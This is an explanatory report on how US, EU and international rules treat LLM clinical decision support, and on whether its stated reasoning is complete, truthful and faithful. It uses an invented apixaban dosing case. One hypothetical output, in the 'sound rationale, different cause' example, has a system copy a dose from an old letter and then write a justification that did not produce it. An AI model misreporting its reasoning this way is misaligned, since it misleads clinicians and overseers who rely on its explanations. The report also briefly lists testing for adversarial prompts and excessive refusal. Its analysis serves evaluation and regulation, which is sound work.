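# Safety and reliability requirements for LLM clinical decision support, and how reasoning quality bears on them

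## What LLM clinical decision support is and what counts as good reasoning

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. Hospitals have used it for decades. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeats a 2014 federal description that includes computerised alerts, order sets for particular conditions, summaries of patient data, documentation templates and diagnostic support. Many of the older tools run on hand-written rules, which a pharmacist who doubts a warning can look up. For example, a rule might show a warning when a certain drug is prescribed and a certain blood result is above a threshold.

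Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain no such rule to look up. A CDS product built on one takes in a patient's record as text and returns a suggested diagnosis or treatment, usually with a written explanation. The clinician can use that explanation, and any sources the product links to, to decide whether to accept the advice. Under US law, CDS software falls outside device regulation if it meets four conditions, one of which (Criterion 4) is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

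### From patient record to recommendation

An LLM is a neural network, made of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, producing the answer one token at a time. Developers do not program in the medical knowledge. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples, and the resulting patterns come from the data rather than from hand-written instructions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Clinicians use systems, which the same report distinguishes from models such as GPT-5. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

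Suppose a doctor asks which anticoagulant (a drug that reduces blood clotting) suits a patient. A typical system retrieves the patient's age, weight, recent blood tests, current drugs and perhaps some old letters from the electronic record and turns them into text. It then searches a library of guidelines and drug labels for relevant passages and adds the best matches to the patient's data, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one long input and generates reasoning and a recommendation. Before the doctor sees the result, the system formats it, attaches links to the retrieved passages and may run a safety filter.

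Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the central step as

T, A = M(x, C)

where the model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces intermediate reasoning T and an answer A. Here x is the doctor's question, C is the extract from the record together with the retrieved passages, and A is the drug and dose. The notation helps to locate faults. If the record query misses a blood test, C is deficient before the model runs, and careful reasoning over the remaining text may not reveal the gap. The notation also has T and A coming out of the same model together. Nothing in it guarantees that A depends on T.

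### Three texts that pass for an explanation

Stated reasoning is the text in which a model explains its answer or works towards it. This text can originate in quite different ways, but in each case the clinician may see it as a short paragraph under a recommendation.

A full chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. Users of earlier models got one by prompting, sometimes with only the words "Let's think step by step". Developers train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to generate one without being asked. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a chain of thought can affect what follows. For example, once a model has written down a patient's kidney result, that result is part of the input from which it computes the dose, though it may make no difference to the dose.

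Some vendors withhold the full chain of thought and show only a summary. The summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out a doubt or a rejected alternative, and readers cannot tell what it left out.

A rationale that the model writes after making a recommendation cannot have produced that recommendation. At best, the rationale accurately describes how the model reached it.

### Four properties

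In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out that medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning, even for human doctors. Their working definition is a process of integrating and updating information, across time and sources, to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem and to reach defensible decisions. They apply it to *expressed* reasoning, meaning what a response shows on the page, and treat how the model arrived there as a separate question. Four narrower properties make this separation workable.

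Reasoning transparency is the extent to which a user or reviewer can see the inputs, sources and logic behind a recommendation. A system can show all its sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

Completeness means that the output leaves out no fact, alternative or warning that should affect the decision. An answer's length doesn't show whether it is complete. Some omissions are more serious than others, so Jiang and colleagues propose sorting each case's facts into required, optional and prohibited items and weighting them by clinical importance, so that missing a contraindication counts for more than missing a minor detail.

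An output is truthful if its statements are correct and no more confident than the evidence warrants. A familiar failure is hallucination, in which a model generates text that looks coherent and plausible but conflicts with the input or the facts. Overstatement is a less obvious failure, such as when a model gives a correct dose but presents it as well proven in a group of patients for whom there is little data.

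Faithfulness means that the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Plausibility is often mistaken for it. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction: plausibility is how far an explanation convinces a reader, faithfulness is how far it reflects the model's reasoning, and only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a strict pass or fail would be unrealistic.

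Researchers use "faithfulness" in different ways. Wang and colleagues treat it as a component of truthfulness. They also warn that much research on text generation uses "faithful" for output that agrees with the user's input, so researchers who report faithful summaries of medical notes may have tested only whether the summaries agree with the notes, and not how the model works.

### One patient and four outputs

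The patient in this example is invented. He is 82, weighs 70 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. He has no heart valve disease. His blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, is 2.5 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula for men converts this into an estimate of creatinine clearance, a standard measure of kidney function:

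(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) = (140 − 82) × 70 ÷ (72 × 2.5) ≈ 23 mL/min

His doctor asks the system for an anticoagulant and a dose, and the system recommends apixaban (Eliquis). The US label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis (revised April 2025), sets the usual dose for atrial fibrillation at 5 mg twice daily. It lowers the dose to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This man meets the age and creatinine criteria, so his dose is 2.5 mg twice daily.

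European labelling supports the same dose for an additional reason. HPRA's *Summary of Product Characteristics* (2026), the Irish medicines regulator's document for a generic apixaban, includes the two-out-of-three rule but also calls for the lower dose on the basis of clearance alone when it is 15 to 29 mL/min, which it classes as severe impairment. Below 15 it does not recommend the drug. If the system ignores his kidney function, only his age counts under either rule, and the resulting dose is 5 mg, twice the correct amount of a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

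Now take four outputs that a US system might give for him.

The system recommends 5 mg twice daily without accounting for kidney function. It explains that this is the usual dose, that the patient is over 80 but weighs more than 60 kg, and that age alone does not justify a reduction. Each of those statements is true, and the explanation is faithful because the model did use age and weight. But the record query covered only the past 30 days, so the model never received the creatinine result from six weeks earlier, and the patient gets twice the correct dose.

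The system recommends 2.5 mg twice daily and lists the patient's age, weight, creatinine and clearance, along with the relevant warnings and alternatives. But it wrongly says that the US label gives the lower dose to every patient with a clearance below 30 mL/min. The US label has no such rule for atrial fibrillation. The model applied something close to the European rule, perhaps because the search returned a European document. The error is harmless for this man, but it would change the dose for a 70-year-old who weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL. That patient has a clearance of about 26 mL/min and meets only one of the US criteria for the lower dose, so the US label keeps him at 5 mg, while the European label would give him 2.5 mg. Applying the misstated rule in the US would halve his dose and could leave him with less protection against stroke than the US label intends.

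*A sound rationale that did not produce the recommendation.* The system recommends 2.5 mg twice daily, states the US rule correctly and names the two criteria that the patient meets. It warns of bleeding and tells the doctor to check for drugs such as ketoconazole and ritonavir, which raise apixaban levels and which the label advises against for patients already on 2.5 mg. It mentions rivaroxaban 15 mg once daily as an alternative, which is the dose that FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Xarelto (March 2026) gives for a clearance of 50 mL/min or less, and adds that the manufacturer did not study patients below 30 mL/min. A pharmacist would find nothing to correct. But the record also contains a discharge letter from a hip replacement three years earlier, which lists apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily, the labelled dose for preventing clots in the 35 days after that operation. The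 model copied the dose from the letter and generated a justification for it.

*The system is right on all counts.* It gives the same recommendation in the same words, but this time the age and creatinine criteria determined the dose.

| Output | Dose | Complete | Truthful | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function omitted | 5 mg, wrong | No | Yes, in each supporting statement | Yes |
| Dosing rule misstated | 2.5 mg, right | Yes | No | Yes |
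| Sound rationale, different cause | 2.5 mg, right | Yes | Yes, in each medical statement | No |
| Right on all counts | 2.5 mg, right | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Changing the input can distinguish the last two rows, which reading alone cannot. Suppose a tester edits the record so that creatinine is 0.9 mg/dL and runs the system again. The patient now meets only the age criterion, so the correct dose is 5 mg. A system that applied the rule will change its dose to 5 mg, while one that copied the letter will stay at 2.5 mg and may well produce a new justification for it. The tester can also delete the letter as a second check. These tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones because, as Jiang and colleagues caution, a changed output does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) documents clinical models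 giving correct answers with reasons that did not drive them.

Transparency helps more in some of these cases than in others. A line on the screen reading "creatinine: no result found" would probably have alerted the doctor to the omission, and a link to the US label would have exposed the misstated rule to anyone who followed it. The hip letter would be harder to catch, because a display of every input would include it among dozens of other documents, with nothing to mark it as the one that mattered.

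How much faithfulness matters depends on how the rationale is used. It seems unnecessary for a doctor who checks every step against the record and the label, because a complete and true rationale justifies the dose however the system produced it. It matters more for a doctor with two minutes who treats a sensible explanation as a sign that the system used the patient's kidney function. It matters most for a hospital committee deciding whether to install the system for thousands of patients, because the committee needs to predict outputs that nobody has seen yet, and a rationale unconnected to the answer is poor evidence for that.

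### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train an LLM in stages, and each stage rewards something different. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and rewards accurate prediction of the next token, whether the text is a current drug label, a superseded one or a forum post. Supervised fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions with model answers, and rewards resemblance to those answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer, and people may prefer an explanation because it is correct or because it reads well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses an automatic check, which Wang and colleagues describe as a simple deterministic function, usually binary and based on the outcome. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward scores the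 intermediate reasoning steps. Developers often alternate between these later techniques and rounds of testing, so several different rewards shape the finished model.

The scores for the invented patient depend on the choice of reward signal. An outcome reward that checks only the dose would give a failing score to the output that omitted kidney function and a full score to the other three, including the one that misstated the rule. A process reward that compares each step with the US label would also penalize the misstated rule, but it would score the remaining two outputs the same because their wording is identical.

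## What United States rules ask of the reasoning shown to clinicians

The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted on 13 December 2016, removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device, including some clinical decision support (CDS) products. Vendors do not need FDA clearance or approval for CDS products outside that definition before hospitals use them. They can still sell products that meet the definition, but those products are subject to the device rules.

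FDA explained how it interprets the Act in its guidance of 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding on FDA or vendors. The word "should" in it means that FDA recommends something, and a vendor may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

### The four criteria

Software must meet all four of these conditions to stay outside device regulation:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from other sensing equipment.
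2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

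Criterion 1 concerns the type of input. An LLM that reads a chest X-ray is a device, while one that reads the radiologist's written report may not be. FDA treats a single blood result as medical information and a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. In one FDA example, even five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor count as a pattern. Many general-purpose LLMs accept images, so a vendor building on one has to decide whether its product will accept them.

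Criterion 2 limits the material that the product may draw on. For information that is not about the patient, FDA means peer-reviewed studies, practice guidelines and similar material that has been independently verified as accurate, reliable, supported by evidence and "not omitting material information". An LLM that works from retrieved guidelines and drug labels can cite such sources. An LLM that answers from its weights alone has a weaker claim to meeting the criterion, because users cannot trace its statements to a source. In a related example, FDA says that software that generates a specific diagnostic recommendation remains a device if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. However, the guidance does not discuss language models and lists "AI/ML techniques" only as one possible method, so applying the example to LLMs is an inference.

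FDA reads "recommendations" in Criterion 3 as options for the clinician to weigh. A list of treatments qualifies, even if ranked, but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not. Applied strictly, this would penalise software for giving a single answer even when only one is sensible. In January 2026, FDA addressed this with a policy of enforcement discretion. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. The product still fails Criterion 3 and is legally a device, so its vendor depends on a policy that FDA could change without new legislation.

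FDA's examples of software that may acceptably give a single answer include a program that recommends one antibiotic after considering symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Another program normally lists several possible diagnoses but gives just one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

An LLM may show one option in some cases and several in others. The invented 82-year-old in the previous section had at least two options, apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily and rivaroxaban 15 mg once daily. If both are clinically appropriate for him, a system that shows only apixaban omits an alternative the doctor should consider. It also falls outside the enforcement discretion, which covers only cases with a single appropriate option.

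### What Criterion 4 covers

The statute requires only that the software be intended to let a clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations. To support that review, FDA recommends a list of disclosures, regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary. Some can go in the labelling (the written information that accompanies the product), while others belong in the output for each patient.

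| What FDA recommends disclosing | Can the model's own explanation supply it? |
|---|---|
| Intended use, intended clinician and intended patients | No. The vendor decides these |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | In part. The model can list what it received |
| A plain-language account of the method, the development data and the validation results | No. The vendor has to write this from its own records |
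| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | In part. The model may not know what is missing |
| How the logic was applied to this patient | It can supply the text, which may or may not be true |

Under FDA's recommendations, an LLM's explanation cannot satisfy Criterion 4 on its own. FDA recommends an account of the product's development and validation that lets clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients, whether the developer kept development and validation data separate, and how well the product performed in clinical studies. A model has no dependable access to those facts. If a doctor asks it how well it performs in patients over 80, it may well generate a plausible but unreliable figure.

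An LLM is better suited to producing the output for each patient. In one of FDA's examples of acceptable software, the product lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease, describes how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guidelines, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. An LLM can easily write the description, but reporting missing information is harder because it requires knowing what the record query should have returned. Ordinary software could check for the expected values before the model runs. This check would have flagged the missing creatinine result in the 5 mg apixaban case.

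FDA also wants recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information", which is close to this report's definition of completeness. But it warns against information overload, and advises vendors to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available. A full chain of thought several pages long may therefore meet the criterion poorly, even if it discloses everything.

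Two of FDA's examples describe software that fails. One suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The labelling covers the intended use, the users and the patients. Despite the large training set, the software fails because the clinician cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

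The other failing product ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. It identifies its inputs clearly but does not provide the full study reports, show which studies best matched the patient, or give the warnings from the drug labels. An LLM product that cites "recent trials" without linking to them would have a similar weakness.

### Whether the displayed basis must be the real one

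FDA's guidance never states that the basis shown to the clinician must be the one that produced the recommendation, but several of its phrases seem to assume this. FDA wants vendors to identify "the inputs used to generate the recommendations" and to make clear "how the logic was applied for the patient". It faults the mammography product for not revealing "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". All three phrases refer to what the software actually did. If a system copies a dose from an old discharge letter but its explanation says the dose was based on the patient's creatinine, the explanation misstates the inputs, the logic and the key variables.

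A vendor could respond that Congress wrote the criterion so that clinicians would use their own judgement and not rely primarily on the software. "Basis" would then mean a justification that a clinician can verify, whether or not it produced the answer. The statutory test also depends on what the software is intended to do, which helps a vendor that designed its display in good faith.

The question hardly arose with older rule-based tools, because they could display the same rule they ran. An LLM's stated justification can differ from what actually produced its recommendation. FDA's wording fits a requirement to show the real basis better than a requirement to show any adequate justification, but the agency has supplied no test to enforce that reading. The closest thing in its guidance is usability testing, which FDA says some developers may need. Such testing can show that clinicians understand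 an explanation, but not that the explanation gives the real basis for the recommendation.

Vendors can avoid part of the problem through design. For example, the LLM could be limited to extracting the patient's age, weight and creatinine from the record, while ordinary code applies the two-out-of-three rule from the apixaban label. The rule on the screen is then the rule that set the dose, and the remaining risk is that the LLM extracted a value wrongly, which a doctor can check. This works where a written rule exists, but it helps much less with an open question such as why an elderly patient has become confused.

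### Urgent decisions

In FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet Criterion 4, no matter how good its explanation is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency links this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead a clinician to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. FDA holds that urgency makes this bias worse.

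Software is therefore a device if it detects possible sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, or if it assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for high-risk patients. Urgency can also lead FDA to treat two otherwise similar products differently. The enforcement discretion for single recommendations can cover software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Similarly, FDA accepts a tool that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway but excludes one that does so for acute back pain after an injury.

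For this criterion, FDA considers the software's intended use, not how busy a particular clinic is. In its examples of acceptable software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to study the guidelines or trials behind the advice. Choosing a long-term anticoagulant is not an emergency, so software for that purpose can meet the criterion even if most of its users have two minutes per patient. Only trials and observation can establish how clinicians behave under those conditions.

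### The August 2026 discussion paper

Once a product is a device, its vendor has to show that it is safe and effective, but FDA has not settled how to judge this for generative AI. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public, and invited comments until 19 October. FDA's page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper does not propose policy changes or specify what evidence vendors should submit, and it leaves open whether FDA already has the legal powers for the approaches it discusses.

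Formal policy may not come soon. The law firm Covington & Burling, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance followed years later. Covington adds that FDA's new paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. The Cures Act criteria still decide that question for decision support.

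#### Two axes of risk

FDA's possible framework places each function on two axes. The first is the function's activity, which has four levels: giving non-directive information, giving information that directs action, taking action under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is the severity of the consequences of relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device regulation specialist, compares the framework to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity.

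Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies take medical software through FDA, gives the fullest public account of the details in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although it is only information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its level. Functions for patients may rank higher than those for clinicians, because patients cannot check the output.

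A recommendation of apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily would probably count as information that directs action, with potentially severe consequences if it is wrong. Covington points out that FDA has not matched regions of the framework's grid to levels of testing or to the three existing classes of medical device, so a vendor cannot yet tell from the framework what evidence such a recommendation would require.

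#### Ten elements of benchmarking

FDA bases its approach to premarket evaluation on how doctors qualify. Neither a doctor nor a device that accepts open-ended questions can be tested on every case that might come up. The developer would first benchmark the device, which means testing it on a large scale without patients, and then confirm its performance in more realistic settings. The tests would cover the finished product that people will use, not just the general-purpose foundation model underneath.

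The ten elements below follow Innolitics' account of the paper. FDA would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk.

| Group | Element | What the tests would probe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognition and escalation of dangerous situations | Time to escalation as a case develops, false reassurance, escalating too much or too little |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation, drift over a long conversation, excessive refusal |
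| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Information gathering and analysis | Completeness of the list of possible diagnoses, follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early |
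| Clinical proficiency | Quantitative analysis | Dosing by weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias |
| Generalizability | Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations |
| Generalizability | Performance in subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels |
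| Agentic conduct | Competence in multi-step tasks | Planning within safety limits, recognising tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

This list clearly covers completeness and truthfulness. A device that left out a likely diagnosis would score lower on information gathering, and one that stated a disputed claim as settled would score lower on calibration. No element is specifically about faithfulness. Despite its name, "task fidelity" concerns clinical knowledge. The communication element includes automation bias, which an unfaithful explanation could worsen, but a tester can score an explanation's effect on users without checking whether it reflects how the model reached its output.

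The robustness element comes closest to a faithfulness test in method, because testers change the input and run the device again. But they reword a question or reorder the facts and expect the same answer, whereas a faithfulness test such as the creatinine edit changes a fact that should alter the answer. Tests of dosing by kidney function might catch the system that copied the hip-surgery dose, but only if some test records contained an old letter with a misleading dose.

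In FDA's discussion of scoring, developers would fix their methods and pass marks in advance, and would base scoring rubrics on guidelines or have experts validate them. Judges, whether people or LLMs, would be independent of both the device company and the model developer. FDA also recognises that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may have become so easy that they no longer separate good devices from better ones, and may not represent real patients.

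#### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not reveal how a device performs in real use, so FDA describes five ways to confirm performance, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

1. Retrospective evaluation, which runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside live care but the clinicians treating the patients do not see its outputs.
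3. Standardised patient interactions, with trained actors playing patients.
4. Clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study, but the choice of method matters when evaluating stated reasoning. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment can show how often the recommended dose is wrong. They cannot show whether a fluent explanation persuades doctors to accept a wrong dose, because the treating doctor never sees the explanation. Clinician adjudicators do read it, but they cannot tell from reading alone whether it reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

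When a question has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. It has not decided how many cases such a comparison needs and asks for advice. Lenz says that pass marks should come from the requirements a developer sets at the start of design, and that FDA's paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

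#### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after

FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors the device more closely once it is in use. The company might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. Drift can come from changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model, according to Digital Health Insights. The paper also discusses change control and a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers could give FDA information about their models.

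Innolitics argues strongly for accepting monitoring after launch in exchange for less premarket evidence. It says a premarket study tests one version of a model in one population, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can reveal unexpected failures, and it continues as the product changes. The firm has a stake in the outcome because it sells regulatory services to device makers, and it has lobbied FDA for this policy since 2024. Lenz is more cautious. FDA has said before that data gathered after sale might fill gaps in premarket evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept the exchange. She adds that some of the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

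The exchange is easier to defend for errors that reviewers can recognise. A clinician who samples 200 outputs will probably notice a dose twice what the label allows, if the creatinine is in the record. To catch unfaithful rationales for correct doses, the company would also have to rerun a sample of cases with key facts altered.

### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments on regulating generative AI, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The respondents included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

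The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that other provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they argue, the developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument conflicts somewhat with Criterion 4, which keeps software outside device regulation on the assumption that the clinician can evaluate each recommendation. A doctor can check a dose against a label, but only the developer is in a position to test the system on thousands of altered cases.

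In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the framework's two axes but argues that companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either one. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, and it wants FDA to decide whether a function is a device at all, including under the Cures Act exclusions, before applying the risk framework. Otherwise, it fears, the grid could become a new classification system in practice, with sharp jumps in regulatory burden that encourage companies to design around category boundaries.

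The Chamber also rejects describing devices in terms of competency, because passing a set of tests might suggest that a device has general, human-like competence. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering patient information or recognising when to escalate, with reports on where the system is reliable, where it is not and what uncertainty remains. Those reports would help a hospital committee more than a single overall grade. The Chamber opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default. It would assess risk by the safeguards between an output and a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output.

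In earlier comments to FDA on monitoring, AdvaMed, a trade group for device companies, warned that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could harm both safety and innovation, and said it preferred to build on existing quality systems, MedTech Dive reported. In its comments, the American Hospital Association pointed to gaps in the monitoring of devices after deployment and asked FDA to update its adverse event reporting to capture problems specific to AI, according to 24x7, a trade magazine.

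Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objects in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that FDA's paper does not mention neurodivergent users. Its benchmarking elements cover subgroups defined by demographics, dialect, accent and literacy, but a device could do well on all of those and still communicate badly with an autistic patient.

### Health record rules and hospital guidance

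Software that FDA does not regulate may still come under rules for electronic health records. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the federal office that certifies record systems, published a transparency rule known as HTI-1. The rule required certified systems, from the start of 2025, to give users access to "source attributes" for decision support tools. Predictive tools, a category broad enough to include LLMs that make recommendations, had 31 of these attributes, including the intended use, uses to avoid, training data, external validation, performance measures and update schedule. Record-system vendors had to supply this information for the predictive tools they provided, but not for those hospitals bought elsewhere.

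Source attributes resemble the labelling that FDA recommends under Criterion 4. They describe the product as a whole, so a hospital can learn from them that the developer validated a tool on older patients, but not why the tool recommended a dose for a particular patient. In December 2025 the office that set these requirements proposed to remove them in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. A hospital that wants the information would do better to require it in the purchase contract than to rely on the federal rule.

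The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. The guidance is voluntary and is for organisations that use AI. Its seven areas are governance, privacy and transparency towards patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. A hospital could use the parts on risk assessment and monitoring to ask a vendor for tests of whether a system's explanations accurately describe how it reached its output, though none of the seven areas specifically addresses this.

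## What European, British and international standards require

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating patients. The EU has no counterpart to the US Criterion 4, under which software can be exempt from device regulation if it shows clinicians the basis for its recommendations.

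### How the EU classes decision support

In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), decided under an older law, the EU's Court of Justice considered a hospital prescribing program that checked drug orders against the patient's own data. It held that software that detects contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device in respect of that function, even if it never acts on the body. An LLM product that recommends a dose of apixaban would clearly qualify as a medical device.

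The intended purpose is what the manufacturer states in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. A general chatbot therefore falls outside the MDR if its developer does not present it as a medical product, even if doctors use it to choose drugs. The MDR does cover a prescribing product that a vendor builds on the same model. A hospital that builds its own tool can be exempt from much of the MDR if it keeps the tool in house and no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, but the tool must still meet the MDR's safety and performance requirements.

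The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 places software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" in class IIa at least. The software moves up to IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must assess the product before sale.

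Read literally, Rule 11 would put the apixaban system in class III, because an overdose can cause fatal bleeding. Under milder guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, the class also depends on how strongly the information steers care and how serious the patient's condition is, so software that only informs a decision can stay in class IIa even when the patient is critically ill. A dose recommendation for a stable outpatient would probably fall in class IIa or IIb.

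The MDR contains little about explanations. Its safety requirements call for "repeatability, reliability and performance", which is difficult for a model that can answer the same question differently on two runs. The instructions must cover residual risks, contraindications and limits on use. None of these requirements covers the reasons the software gives for a particular recommendation.

Article 7 may cover those reasons indirectly. It forbids manufacturers to mislead users in labelling or advertising by "ascribing functions and properties to the device which the device does not have". A vendor would arguably breach it by advertising that its product "shows you why it chose this dose" if the model in fact chooses the dose and writes an unconnected justification afterwards. This argument is untested, and a vendor could avoid it by promising only "supporting information".

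### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act of 2024 builds on the device classes. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. Rule 11 therefore puts almost all LLM decision support that qualifies as a device in the high-risk group. Three of the Act's articles directly affect what clinicians see.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations and professionals that use the system. The provider must also supply instructions for use containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information". This wording comes close to requiring completeness and truthfulness, but it applies only to the instructions. A provider could meet it even if the product omitted a contraindication from one answer in fifty.

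The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information "relevant to explain its output". This provision does not require a vendor to add such a capability to a product that lacks one, although the vendor would then have more trouble showing that users can interpret the output.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

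Article 15 requires a system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the accuracy figures and the metrics used in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum score, and a provider could meet the wording by reporting how often the final answers are correct, without evaluating the explanations.

The wording, like "basis" in Criterion 4, does not specify whether an explanation must reflect what actually produced the output. Recital 72, part of the Act's preamble, supports the stricter reading by referring to enabling deployers to "understand how the AI system works", but recitals do not themselves create duties.

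The Act requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before sale that records, among other design choices, "what the system is designed to optimise for". For an LLM trained by reinforcement learning, a natural reading would include the type of reward, such as an outcome or process reward. Notified bodies and authorities can examine this documentation, but hospitals have no general right to see it.

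Most vendors of clinical products did not train the underlying model and may not know what it was designed to optimise for. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a similar record of this, which the EU's AI Office can request. Developers must also tell companies building on the model about its capabilities and limitations, technical integration and training data, but they need not disclose the optimisation target. A clinical vendor would have to obtain that by contract.

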